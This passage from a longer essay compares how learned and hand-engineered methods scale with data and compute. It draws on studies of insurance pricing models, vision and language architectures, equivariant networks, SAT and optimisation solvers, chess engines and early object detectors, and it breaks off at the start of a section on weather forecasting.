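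The linear model seems to be approaching a higher floor of its own, although Richman's curve fits gave every type of model the same floor, 0.28749. With that shared floor, the slope is 0.09 for the linear model and 0.25 for the plain networks, which makes the crossing look like the result of the networks' steeper slope. But the linear model's fitted slope falls from 0.12 over the three smallest samples to 0.04 over the three largest, as one would expect if its floor were higher. With the higher floor, its slope over the last four samples is 1, so it approaches its limit quickly and then has almost nothing left to gain.

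#### How certain the crossing is

The figure of 360,000 depends on a gap of only 0.00017 at 404,000 records. Richman trained every model five times from different random starting points and averaged the predictions before scoring them. With the full data, single runs had a standard deviation of 0.00009 for the largest network and 0.00002 for the linear model, so the gap is not much larger than the noise of individual runs.

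The averaging itself matters more, since at full data it lowered the largest network's deviance by 0.00060 and the linear model's by 0.00002. If the smallest network gained at least a third as much from averaging at 404,000 records, a single such network would still have done worse than the linear model. The crossing near 360,000 records therefore applies to groups of five networks, and an insurer that trained just one might need considerably more data.

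For another pair of models in the study, the crossing point depends on the measure. TabM is a network that trains many slightly different versions of itself, which share most of their parameters. Richman also built a hybrid of TabM and a transformer. The hybrid was better at 1.01 million records. At 2.02 million, TabM was ahead by 0.00004 when Richman averaged the predictions, but the hybrid won all five comparisons between single runs. TabM had a clear lead on both measures only at 3.03 million. The crossing therefore falls between one and two million records for averaged predictions, and between two and three million for single runs.

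These comparisons account only for randomness in training. Richman did not estimate how much the results would change with a different set of test policies. He also split the records at random instead of testing on later years, when driving habits or prices may have changed. The data come from a single insurer.

#### Human knowledge and compute

The linear model is the most engineered method in any of these experiments, but less engineered than the models insurers use. Richman left out the terms for combinations of factors that an actuary would normally add by hand. Good terms would lower the model's floor and delay the crossing. The networks also benefited from human work, since they used the insurer's rating factors, with ages and other continuous quantities sorted into bands as actuaries usually do.

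An insurer's choice of model depends on more than the model's score. When trained on all the data, the largest plain network had a deviance about 0.5% lower than the linear model's. Richman does not estimate how such differences would affect profit, because profit also depends on claim sizes, expenses and competition. Many US states also require insurers to file their pricing models, and regulators there may not accept a large neural network.

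The linear model's early lead also depends on which model it is compared with. The hybrid was already ahead at 202,000 records, with a deviance of 0.29282 against the linear model's 0.29343. If those two curves cross at all, they cross below the smallest sample in the study.

Plotting performance against the amount of data leaves out how much compute the networks needed for training. For each pass through the full dataset, the largest plain network needed about 5,000 times as much arithmetic as the linear model, and a medium-sized hybrid needed about two million times as much. Richman also plotted the best score achieved at each level of compute. The linear model was best at the lowest levels, plain networks came next, and versions of TabM were best at the highest. The order of the methods is therefore similar when performance is plotted against compute, but the hybrid, which led on small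 samples, is less attractive once its compute is counted.

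## Whether general methods improve faster with scale

If general methods improve faster with scale, they should have steeper performance curves than more structured methods on the same task. Researchers have tested this by fitting scaling laws to neural networks with more and less built-in structure. All of these methods are learned, so the experiments cannot show how a hand-written program would scale.

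The first large set of measurements suggested that the architecture makes almost no difference to the slope. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks for four kinds of task, roughly doubling the sample size at each step. They searched for the best model size for each sample, which took about 50 years of processor time.

| Task | Networks compared | Slope against data |
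|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | two kinds of recurrent network | 0.066 |
| Predicting the next character | one network, two training algorithms | 0.094 and 0.095 |
| German–English translation | one network | 0.128 |
| Speech recognition | two networks | 0.30 |
| Labelling photographs | one family of convolutional networks | 0.31 |

The slopes differ almost fivefold between tasks but hardly at all between networks for the same task. Better architectures and training algorithms only shifted the curve. For example, one change in the training algorithm lowered the character model's error by about 5% at every sample size.

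Hestness and colleagues suggested that researchers could compare architectures on small datasets and expect the ranking to hold on large ones, because parallel curves with equal floors never cross. The small datasets would still need to be large enough for the networks to do better than guessing. Banko and Brill had concluded that a ranking on small datasets might not hold on large ones, after the ranking changed in their billion-word experiment.

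The two results are compatible because Banko and Brill compared very different learners, while Hestness and colleagues compared similar ones. For photographs, Hestness and colleagues tried only convolutional networks, so they could not have noticed a difference between those and a more general design. The slope also depends on how error is measured. The same networks had a slope of 0.31 when only the first guess counted and 0.49 when a correct answer anywhere in five guesses counted.

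### Why the task might set the slope

One explanation is that data contain a few common patterns and a great many rare ones. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, assume that a task consists of separate patterns and that the k-th most common one occurs with a frequency proportional to k^(−α), where α is greater than 1. A model trained on D examples has probably met every pattern with a frequency well above 1/D, which means roughly the first D^(1/α) patterns. Its remaining error is the combined frequency of all the rarer ones. This shrinks as

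D^(−(α−1)/α).

The slope depends only on α, which describes the data. If the model has to see each pattern several times before learning it, the curve shifts but its slope stays the same. A slope of 0.066, as in word prediction, corresponds to an α of about 1.07, and a slope of 0.30, as in speech recognition, to about 1.43. These values are calculated from the measured slopes, so they illustrate the theory but don't test it.

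For the case where model size is the limit, Zou and colleagues assume that a model with N parameters can store about N^γ patterns, where γ measures how efficiently the architecture uses its parameters. The slope against model size is then γ(α−1), so a better architecture could steepen this curve even if it had no effect on the curve against data.

Another group of theories, including one by Sharma and Kaplan, ties the slope to the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. More dimensions mean a flatter curve, as with the minimax rates for flexible methods. Built-in knowledge could then steepen the curve by removing dimensions, but only if it removed a large share of them.

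### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Less closely related designs can be compared in image recognition. Convolutional networks have built-in assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and, as Brooks pointed out, that an object looks the same wherever it appears. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words. It has to learn from examples how the patches relate in space.

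Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, pretrained vision transformers and convolutional networks on large image collections and tested them on ImageNet. With 9 million pretraining images, a small transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that took about as long to run, but with 90 million or more it did better. A larger pair of networks showed the same reversal.

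The exact position of this crossing is uncertain. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used the same training settings for every sample size, and Viering and Loog warn that this distorts learning curves because the best settings can depend strongly on the amount of data. More regularisation would probably have helped the transformers on the small samples, but it might not have removed their deficit. In a separate comparison on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the convolutional networks still performed better after Dosovitskiy and colleagues had tuned the transformers' regularisation.

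There was no such reversal when performance was plotted against compute. With pretraining on the full collection of 303 million images, the transformers needed only a quarter to half as much compute as convolutional networks to reach the same performance. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also built hybrids, which pass a picture through convolutional layers before the transformer. The hybrids performed slightly better than pure transformers at small compute budgets and equally well at large ones, so built-in convolution stopped helping as compute grew but did not reduce performance.

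The paper also reported that the convolutional networks levelled off sooner as the data grew. Later work disputed that this was a property of convolution. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) combined design improvements that researchers had mostly studied separately into a convolutional network that competed well with leading vision transformers. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) complained that many papers had compared transformers with weak, outdated convolutional networks. They pretrained a stronger family, NFNets, on about 4 billion images. The networks' error on held-out images fell along a straight line on log-log axes, with no sign of a plateau.

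| Network | Type | Pretraining, in thousands of core-hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 110 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 280 | 90.45% |

Smith and colleagues estimated the transformers' training times on the same type of chip for which they had optimised the NFNets. The comparison also covers only the top of the compute range, and nobody fitted a curve to the transformers in the same experiment, so the similar results do not prove that the slopes are equal. But they show that convolution had not imposed a noticeably higher floor by this point. The 2020 plateau probably belonged to one older design, and a better design shifted the structured method's curve.

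Smith and colleagues thought their work reinforced Sutton's lesson, because compute and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible architectures. The result supports his case for scale, but it does not support removing structure, since the network with more structure did just as well.

A similar pattern appears when vision networks are judged by how closely their internal activity matches recordings from primate brains. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) reports that fully convolutional networks matched the recordings fairly well even before training. Less constrained networks needed more data to match them as well, but with enough training the differences between architectures faded.

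### Eleven architectures for language

The best evidence that a more general method improves faster with scale comes from language models. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained about 100 models with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters, and fitted a straight line to each architecture's performance against the number of operations per pass. Chung, who later drew the three curves for methods with different amounts of structure, was a co-author. The slopes below measure gains in performance, so a higher slope means faster improvement. They are not comparable with the exponents above.

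| Architecture | Main difference from the plain transformer | Slope, predicting text | Slope, later language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | none | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Evolved Transformer | adds convolutions | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Lightweight convolution | replaces attention with local filters | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Performer | approximates attention to save compute | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Switch Transformer | uses only part of the network for each token | 0.23 | 0.14 |
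| ALBERT | shares parameters across all layers | 0.08 | −0.12 |

The plain transformer had the steepest slope on both measures, though it was not always the best model at a given size. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the Evolved Transformer scored higher at the two smallest sizes, with 66.2 points to the plain transformer's 65.3 at the second. At the next size, it scored 70.5 to the plain transformer's 74.0, and it stayed behind at larger sizes.

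The network with local filters fell behind by a wider margin. At the smallest size, its error in predicting text was 2.50, compared with 2.47 for the plain transformer. At the largest size, its error was 1.75, compared with 1.49 for the transformer, even though it used more operations. It had also almost stopped improving, with an error of 1.76 at the second-largest size.

Some of the other slopes are less trustworthy. Tay and colleagues fitted each line to at most a handful of sizes and did not allow for a floor. They trained every model for the same number of steps, with much the same recipe, which came from earlier work on plain transformers. They also warned that they had scaled the largest Switch Transformer poorly. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* points out that later scaling laws for mixtures of experts, the type of model Switch is,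 predict that their advantage over ordinary transformers grows with compute. The low slope for Switch in the table therefore probably reflects how Tay and colleagues scaled it.

### Rigid bodies: equal slopes

Some assumptions from physics are exactly true. For example, when a molecule is rotated, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. An ordinary network has to learn this rule from examples, while an equivariant network satisfies it for any parameter values. Experiments with equivariant networks therefore directly test Sutton's advice against building in symmetries.

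*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one of similar design, using training budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 operations. Each network received the surfaces of three to ten simulated rigid objects at two moments as they fell and collided, and had to predict their positions at a third. Even the ordinary transformer had some human knowledge built in, because its final step forced each object to move as a rigid body. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of one further assumption, symmetry under rotations, reflections and shifts in position.

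The equivariant transformer had about half the error of the ordinary one at every compute budget. The fitted slopes were 0.236 for the equivariant model and 0.268 for the ordinary one, with 95% confidence intervals that overlap almost entirely. At a slope of 0.268, halving the ordinary model's error takes about 13 times as much compute. If the central estimates were exactly right, the ordinary model would catch up at around 10^27 operations, 100 million times the largest budget in the experiment. But the slopes may equally well be the same, in which case it would never catch up.

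The two models have similar slopes on the compute axis but very different slopes for data and model size. Error fell with the number of training tokens at an exponent of 0.73 for the equivariant model and 0.38 for the ordinary one. For the number of parameters, the exponents were 0.35 and 0.91, respectively. Combining each model's two exponents, α and β, as αβ/(α+β) gives nearly the same compute exponent for both. Symmetry therefore appears to steepen the curve if only data is measured, and to flatten it if only model size is measured.

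Brehmer and colleagues also fixed the compute budget at 10^18 operations and varied the amount of distinct data. The equivariant model's lead grew as data became scarcer. Data augmentation (randomly rotating, reflecting and shifting the training scenes) closed this gap when the ordinary model made thousands of passes over a small dataset. When every scene was new, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant model kept its lead.

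The equivariant model's practical lead may be smaller, because Brehmer and colleagues counted idealised operations and the model used the hardware less efficiently. Two models with the same operation count could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten, which would cancel most of a 13-fold saving.

### Molecular forces: steeper slopes

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* that symmetry does change the slope. Their networks predicted the energy of a molecule and the force on each atom, which chemists otherwise calculate with quantum-mechanical methods that require a lot of computation. The training set had 34 million samples. All four architectures pass messages between atoms but represent geometry differently.

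| Architecture | How it represents geometry | Slope against compute | Extra compute to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | raw relative positions | 0.14 | 132 times |
| EGNN | vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.17 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.26 | 15 times |
| eSEN | higher-order tensors, with finer angular detail | 0.40 | 6 times |

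The advantage of the more structured networks therefore grows with compute. The order was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time on identical hardware, so inefficient processor use did not cancel the effect. The slopes against data and model size also increased down the table.

According to the fitted formulas, eSEN starts behind GemNet-OC and overtakes it at about 10^16 operations. This reverses the usual picture, because eSEN has both the more elaborate geometry and the steeper curve.

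Training the unconstrained network to respect symmetry did not have the same effect. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added a penalty for wrong predictions on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The compute slope stayed the same, and each training step used about six times as much compute. In another test, they trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes. Random rotations kept the unconstrained network from overfitting and restored its original slope, but eSEN's lead over it still grew.

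Theories that depend only on the dimension of the data cannot easily explain these results. The molecules have about 27 atoms on average, so describing one takes about 81 coordinates, and rotational symmetry removes only three. If the slope were inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, removing three would raise it by about 4%, but eSEN's slope is nearly three times that of the unconstrained network.

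Symmetry may not fully explain the differences in slope. The four architectures also differ in other ways, and GemNet-OC has a steeper slope than EGNN although both respect rotations. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also compared versions of eSEN and found a steeper slope when they allowed higher-order tensors. All these versions obey the same symmetry, so the improvement came from describing the geometry in more detail. The unconstrained network may also have been a weak baseline. It got worse when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh made it deeper, and they left out ordinary transformers because those were unstable in training.

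### Why the two studies disagree

Brehmer and colleagues matched their two designs more closely, so their result better isolates the effect of symmetry. The tasks also differ. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that their equivariant model could represent free flight and gravity very efficiently but needed much more ordinary computation to detect collisions. If collisions dominate the remaining error at large budgets, symmetry would lower the curve without making it steeper. In molecules, the detailed arrangement of neighbouring atoms matters throughout, which may be why a richer geometric description continues to help.

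Both studies are small by the standards of commercial AI. Brehmer and colleagues stopped at 10^19 operations, about a millionth of what the largest language models of the time used. Each of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's models had to fit in the memory of one processor.

AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 system for predicting the structure of proteins and the molecules they bind to, uses a non-equivariant architecture with data augmentation. Brehmer and colleagues report that its developers found no benefit from equivariance. This is a serious counterexample to any claim that large models need built-in symmetry. It is weaker evidence about which approach improves faster with scale, because one system's design does not show how the performance of each alternative changes with scale. The finding may also reflect the scarcity of measured protein structures, since augmentation works best when a model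 sees the same examples many times.

### Steeper slopes without knowledge of the task

By 2026 there was also evidence that architecture can change the slope in language modelling, where Hestness and colleagues had found no such effect. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* tests several changes to a standard transformer and tunes the training recipe separately for each. One, the boundary operator, rescales the signal between blocks of layers and adds back an earlier representation of the text. Another is model growth, mentioned earlier, which adds layers partway through training.

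| Change to the transformer | Compute advantage at 10^18 operations | At 10^20 operations |
|---|---|---|
| More layers for the same width | 1.08 times | 1.08 times |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 times | 1.25 times |
| Boundary operator and growth in depth | 1.30 times | 1.55 times |

The growing advantages imply that the boundary operator steepens the curve by about 2%, or about 4% with growth added. These differences are tiny compared with those for molecules, but they seem to be real. The researchers trained a further model with eight times the compute of any run used in the fit, and its error was slightly lower than the formula predicted.

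These improvements contain no knowledge of language. They help a deep network use its layers. The suggested reason for the steeper slope is that larger models have more layers that can go underused. This fits Sutton's later view that AI needs sophisticated algorithms, provided they scale.

The experiments also suggest why earlier studies could have missed differences in slope. When the boundary operator was trained with the standard transformer's settings, its slope advantage disappeared. Using the same settings for every architecture can favour the one they were developed for. This weakens both the claim that all slopes are equal and Tay and colleagues' finding that the plain transformer has the steepest slope.

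### Exact and approximate assumptions

The amount of built-in structure does not predict the slope. Whether the structure rules out something that a larger model could use seems to matter more. Local filters are the clearest case of structure that flattens a curve. A word can depend on another word many sentences earlier, and a network that sees mostly nearby words loses that information. The restriction does little harm to a small model, which could not have used such distant connections anyway, but it harms a large model a great deal. The Performer's approximation of attention may do similar harm.

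Rotational symmetry rules out only wrong answers, so it adds no floor, but it does not guarantee a steeper slope, as the rigid-body experiment shows. EGNN satisfies this constraint exactly but represents geometry only coarsely, and its slope is barely better than the unconstrained network's. The large gains came from architectures that combined the exact constraint with a detailed description of how atoms are arranged.

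Convolution lies in between. Objects do not look exactly the same everywhere in a photograph, and distant parts of it can be related. But each layer of a convolutional network combines information from a wider area than the last, so the assumption of locality restricts the whole network much less than it restricts a single layer. This may be why convolution helped with little data and performance had not visibly plateaued after training on billions of images.

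## How much engineered systems gained from faster hardware

Running an old hand-written program on a newer computer directly tests whether engineered methods level off. If its performance curve is flat, the program will do no better than it did on the old computer.

Historical records alone cannot show how much engineered systems gained from faster hardware, because programs and computers improved over the same years. To separate the two effects, researchers run an old and a new program on both an old and a new computer. Running the same program on both computers shows how far it moves along its own performance curve, while running both programs on the same computer shows how far the curve has shifted.

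The size of the shift may depend on the computer, because developers tune their software for the machines of their time. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a blog post that proposes such a test for chess, gives a made-up example in which the new program needs 1% of the old computer's power to beat the old program, but the old program would need 10,000 times the new computer's power to compete with the new one.

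### Logic solvers on old and new computers

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) applied the crossed design to Boolean satisfiability (SAT). A SAT solver takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and has to find values that meet every condition or prove that none exist. Programmers write its search procedure by hand.

Fichte and colleagues gave six solvers the same 200 problems on a 1999 computer with a Pentium III processor and on a 2019 computer with a Xeon. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory per problem.

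| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The old solvers averaged 80 solved problems on the new computer, and the new solvers averaged 94 on the old one. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. The two groups tied at 124 when a problem counted as solved if at least one of a group's three solvers solved it.

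Each solver's gain matters more for the crossing-curves model. The new computer barely helped Grasp, but it let siege solve two and a half times as many problems. Satz (1998), another solver of the period, also improved little, from 7 problems solved to 9.

How much a solver gains from faster hardware seems to depend on its algorithm. Fichte and colleagues also tested several solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style, without special hardware tricks. His basic backtracking solver solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one. With an added step that simplifies each problem, it went from 4 to 45. His solver that learns from dead ends to avoid repeating them went from 31 to 98. The basic solver's lack of improvement is not surprising, because the time such a search takes can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so a much faster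 computer may solve only slightly larger problems.

Faster hardware let the new solvers solve an average of 97 more problems, compared with 27 more for the old solvers. The new solvers might have gained even more if the test had contained more than 200 problems. This is some evidence against Sutton's claim that methods become worse at using computation as people add to them. However, the additions were mostly better ways to search, and Sutton counts search among the general methods.

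MapleSat19 had the largest gain, partly because it did so badly on the old computer. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it for modern machines. The counts also depend on the choice of problems, since a solver gains most when many of them are just slightly too hard for it on the old computer. Fichte and colleagues chose problems that were neither trivial for modern solvers nor hopeless for old ones.

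### Faster solvers that solve few new problems

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) studied solvers, which are programs that companies use for planning. In linear programming, the solver chooses quantities, such as the output of each factory, to minimise cost within given limits. In mixed-integer programming, some quantities, such as the number of trucks, must be whole numbers. This usually makes the problem much harder and requires a search.

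Koch and colleagues estimated the effect of hardware by running old code on both a Pentium III and a recent desktop computer, which was about 20 times faster. They estimated the effect of algorithms by running solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the recent computer. For each problem, they compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one.

| Type of problem | Speed-up from hardware | Speed-up from algorithms | Combined |
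|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | about 20 times | about 9 times | about 180 times |
| Mixed-integer | about 20 times | about 50 times | about 1,000 times |

These averages hide enormous variation. On nine selected problems, the combined speed-up ranged from 33 to almost 44,000.

The averages also cover only problems that both generations of solvers could finish within a day. Of 240 mixed-integer problems in a standard collection, none of the old solvers could solve 149, even with 24 hours on the modern computer. The new solvers solved these in 104 seconds on average (a geometric mean). More time would probably not have helped the old solvers much, since twelve times as much compute, 24 hours instead of 2, let them solve only 14 more problems.

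Whether an old solver's curve is flat thus depends on what the vertical axis measures. New hardware makes the solver 20 times faster on problems it could already solve, but lets it solve few additional mixed-integer problems. Linear programs are different, because old solvers can handle nearly all of today's problems given enough time and memory.

The speed-up from algorithms also depends on how much time the solvers get. If an unsolved problem counts as taking exactly the time limit, the mixed-integer speed-up is a factor of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Koch and colleagues give these numbers to warn that the choice of limit can inflate the result. The numbers are also consistent with the crossing-curve model, in which the compute-equivalent gain grows with compute if the older method has the flatter curve.

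Newer hardware does not help all programs equally, and plotting them on a shared compute axis hides this difference. Koch and colleagues note that old programs get almost no automatic benefit from additional processor cores, because somebody first has to redesign the algorithm to work in parallel. In 2020, none of the leading solvers used graphics processors, the chips on which most neural networks train. Those chips are best at arithmetic on full tables of numbers, while solvers mostly work with tables that are nearly all zeros.

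People are still improving the solvers, so the engineered curve continues to shift. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) adds two search heuristics to a widely used free solver, among many other changes. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* reports that some solvers that Chinese companies have launched since 2019 now rank among the top performers on standard benchmarks. However, Koch and colleagues found that each new idea helps with a smaller share of problems.

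### The role of computing in five fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) took a broader but less controlled approach in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They collected historical data on performance and computing power in five fields and fitted a line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained by computing power |
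|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather | error of three-day temperature forecasts lower by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% |
| Offshore oil drilling by BP | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

(Elo is a rating scale for players. A lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%, with a draw counting as half a win.)

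In all five fields, each tenfold increase in computing power produced about the same improvement, so steady gains required exponentially more computing power. When Thompson and colleagues fitted power laws instead, the exponents were between 0.02 and 0.11. For temperature forecasts, the exponent was between 0.02 and 0.04, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. At the three-day exponent of 0.0355, halving the error takes about 300 million times as much computing power.

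These results count against a strict plateau, but they do not show how much any one engineered program gains from hardware. Computing power rose so steadily that the calendar year alone explains 98% of the variation in the logarithm of computing power for weather and 88% for chess. Any other factor that improved steadily, such as the quality of the programs, would therefore correlate with performance almost as well. Thompson and colleagues reply that specialists in these fields have shown by experiment that more computing power improves results. This is good evidence that computing power helps, but it does not establish how much of the progress it caused. Thompson and colleagues also acknowledge that their estimates implicitly include algorithmic changes made to take advantage of larger computers.

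The fields also differ in how well they represent engineered methods. The Go data include AlphaGo and the protein data include AlphaFold, both learned systems. The protein estimate rests on only five systems. The oil estimate is hard to take literally, because BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold in 21 years, which at 43 points per tenfold increase would raise its success rate by 228 percentage points. The regression can accommodate this only because it also estimates that drilling became harder by 14 points a year.

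#### An old chess program on a modern computer

A test of a single chess program suggests that faster hardware had a smaller effect. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, the blogger hippke (2021) tested Rebel 6, a strong 1990s program with a hand-written evaluation of positions. Rebel had a rating of 2,415 on a 90-megahertz Pentium. hippke gave it about 200 times as much compute and had it play 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, a leading program from 2021. Rebel drew 18 games and lost the rest, which implies a rating of about 2,689.

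Hardware therefore added about 274 points, or 23% of the original gap between the two programs. This is roughly 120 points per tenfold increase in compute, half of what Thompson and colleagues estimated for chess. These figures are rough because the match result alone is uncertain by 63 points either way, and the two programs' ratings come from different lists. The remaining 77% includes more than hand-written improvements, since Stockfish added a small neural network to its evaluation in 2020.

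hippke attributes Rebel's modest gain to diminishing returns. An older experiment supports this. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, describes matches from the 1970s between versions of the program Belle that differed only in how many moves ahead they searched. Each additional level was worth about 200 points up to a rating of 2,000 and less after that. One more level takes about six times the speed, so the early gain was roughly 257 points per tenfold increase. Rebel was already well above 2,000 when it started.

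The gain from faster hardware also depends on the program. hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, gained 189 points from eight times as much compute. As with the SAT solvers, the newer program made better use of additional compute than the older one, Rebel, even though Stockfish 3 was much stronger.

#### Grace's survey of six areas

Grace's survey covers SAT solving, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, planning problems and machine learning. Grace took the overall rate of improvement in performance and subtracted a rough estimate of hardware's contribution. Gains from better algorithms were about 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, so hardware accounted for about half to two thirds of the total.

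Chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and the noisy evidence was consistent with hardware providing about half of that. Hardware also accounted for roughly half of the progress in Go and in physics simulation. Its share of the progress in factoring was unclear. The factoring record grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, while computing power increased ten-thousand-fold.

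Grace calls the survey a collection of first glances and warns about bias in how its examples were found. The simulation data, for instance, come from a report that argued for funding large simulations, so its authors had reason to pick cases of fast progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) raises a similar concern about the planning data, because the chief executive of a solver company designed the benchmark and did the analysis. Both biases would exaggerate progress in software and so understate hardware's contribution.

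Go provides the clearest curves for individual programs. Before deep learning took over, the best Go programs chose moves by simulating many random continuations of the game. Grace reports that doubling the number of simulations added around 100 Elo points, though later doublings added less.

### Image templates that stopped improving

The plateau in engineered performance is easier to find in computer vision. Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2012) asked in *Do We Need More Training Data or Better Models for Object Detection?* whether the dominant detectors of the time would keep improving as datasets grew. These detectors used HOG, the hand-designed edge features described earlier. A detector compared each part of a photograph with one or more templates, such as the typical pattern of edges in a bus seen from the side. It learned the templates from examples, but people had designed the features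 and the templates' rigid form.

For 11 kinds of object, Zhu and colleagues collected about ten times as many training examples as the standard benchmark offered. In an extended version of the study, *Do We Need More Training Data?* (2015), they report that performance levelled off at around ten templates per object and 100 examples per template. Keeping the regularisation setting fixed, a common mistake, could make a detector worse as data was added, so they chose the setting again for each sample size.

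The HOG features were not the limiting factor. In a face-detection test, the rigid templates reached an average precision of 76% with 900 training faces. Average precision combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of faces found. A model that used the same features but could move parts such as the eyes and mouth relative to each other reached 91% with fewer than 200 training faces. By extrapolation, the rigid templates would have needed about 10 billion faces to match it.

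That improvement came from more human knowledge. The better model learned from faces on which people had marked the position of each part, and its designers had chosen how the parts connect. A version that learned the parts on its own reached only 79%. Part models also eventually gained little from more data. *Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models* (2015) found that a part-based car detector trained on a full dataset performed only 1% better than one trained on a third of it.

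Even the rigid templates had not quite reached a plateau. Their performance still rose roughly in a straight line when Zhu and colleagues plotted it against the logarithm of the number of examples, as in Banko and Brill's experiment with text. But the rise was too slow to matter in practice. For motorbikes, the object with the steepest curve, reaching 95% would have taken about a trillion examples.

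The performance curve for these templates is flat when plotted against the compute used at run time. Once the detector has compared every template with every part of the picture, it has nothing left to calculate, so a faster computer only produces the same answer sooner. The same is true of a fixed list of rules or a formula that takes a few measurements, such as the one that converts the lengths of a child's hand bones to an age.

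A chess program can use more compute to look further ahead, and a simulation can use it to divide space into smaller pieces. Oil companies have also benefited from more compute. In the late 1970s, computers were too slow for detailed three-dimensional models of the rock below ground, so companies pieced together two-dimensional slices. Three-dimensional modelling became feasible in the early 1980s. Thompson and colleagues cite success rates of 70% for wells drilled with it and 30% to 35% for wells drilled without it. Faster hardware made this improvement possible, but people still had to write the three-dimensional programs.

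### How a rising engineered curve delays the crossing

An engineered method that improves with compute is harder to overtake. By the slope formula, if the learned method's error is currently R times the engineered method's, the compute available to both has to grow by a factor of

R^(1/(b−a))

before the curves cross. The table uses the earlier example, in which the learned method has twice the error and a slope b of 0.15. The last column assumes that compute becomes ten times cheaper every five years and that budgets stay fixed.

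| Engineered slope a | Additional compute needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat) | about 100 times | 10 years |
| 0.035 | about 400 times | 13 years |
| 0.05 | about 1,000 times | 15 years |
| 0.10 | about a million times | 30 years |
| 0.15 or more | no crossing | never |

The second row is close to the slope Thompson and colleagues found for three-day temperature forecasts, though their slope includes the effect of better programs. A slope this small delays the crossing by only about three years. If the engineered method improves at least as fast as the learned one, the learned method catches up only if the engineered method eventually reaches a higher floor.

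The table assumes that both methods benefit equally from new hardware, which the solver studies contradict. If usable compute grows by a factor of g_E a year for the engineered method and g_L for the learned one, the wait in years is

t = ln R / (b·ln g_L − a·ln g_E).

Koch and colleagues' 20-fold hardware speed-up over two decades is only about 16% a year. If the engineered method's compute grows at that rate while the learned method's grows tenfold every five years (about 58% a year), the wait for the learned method to overtake falls from 15 years to 11 with an engineered slope of 0.05, and from 30 years to 13 with a slope of 0.10. An engineered program may therefore improve substantially with more compute but slowly over time, because it cannot use much of the new hardware.

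Better algorithms partly make up for this. In mixed-integer programming, hardware and algorithms together made solvers about 1,000 times faster in 20 years, or 41% a year. If the engineered method's effective compute grows at that rate, the wait for a slope of 0.05 is about 13 years.

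## Weather forecasting: learned models against physics models

Weather forecasting has an unusually complete record of a learned method overtaking an engineered one. Forecasters can check every forecast within days, and they score physics models and learned models on the same measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs what many researchers consider the leading physics model, now runs a learned model alongside it.

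### How a physics forecast works

A physics forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, 2015). To produce the analysis, a computer makes a short forecast from the previous one, compares it with millions of observations and adjusts the starting point until the forecast matches the observations as closely as possible. The computer then applies the equations for air motion, mass, heat and gases at every point of a three-dimensional grid to calculate the state a few minutes later, and repeats. Approximate formulas represent anything smaller than the grid spacing, such as individual clouds. Because small errors in the analysis grow quickly, forecasters also run an ensemble of dozens of forecasts from slightly different starting points.

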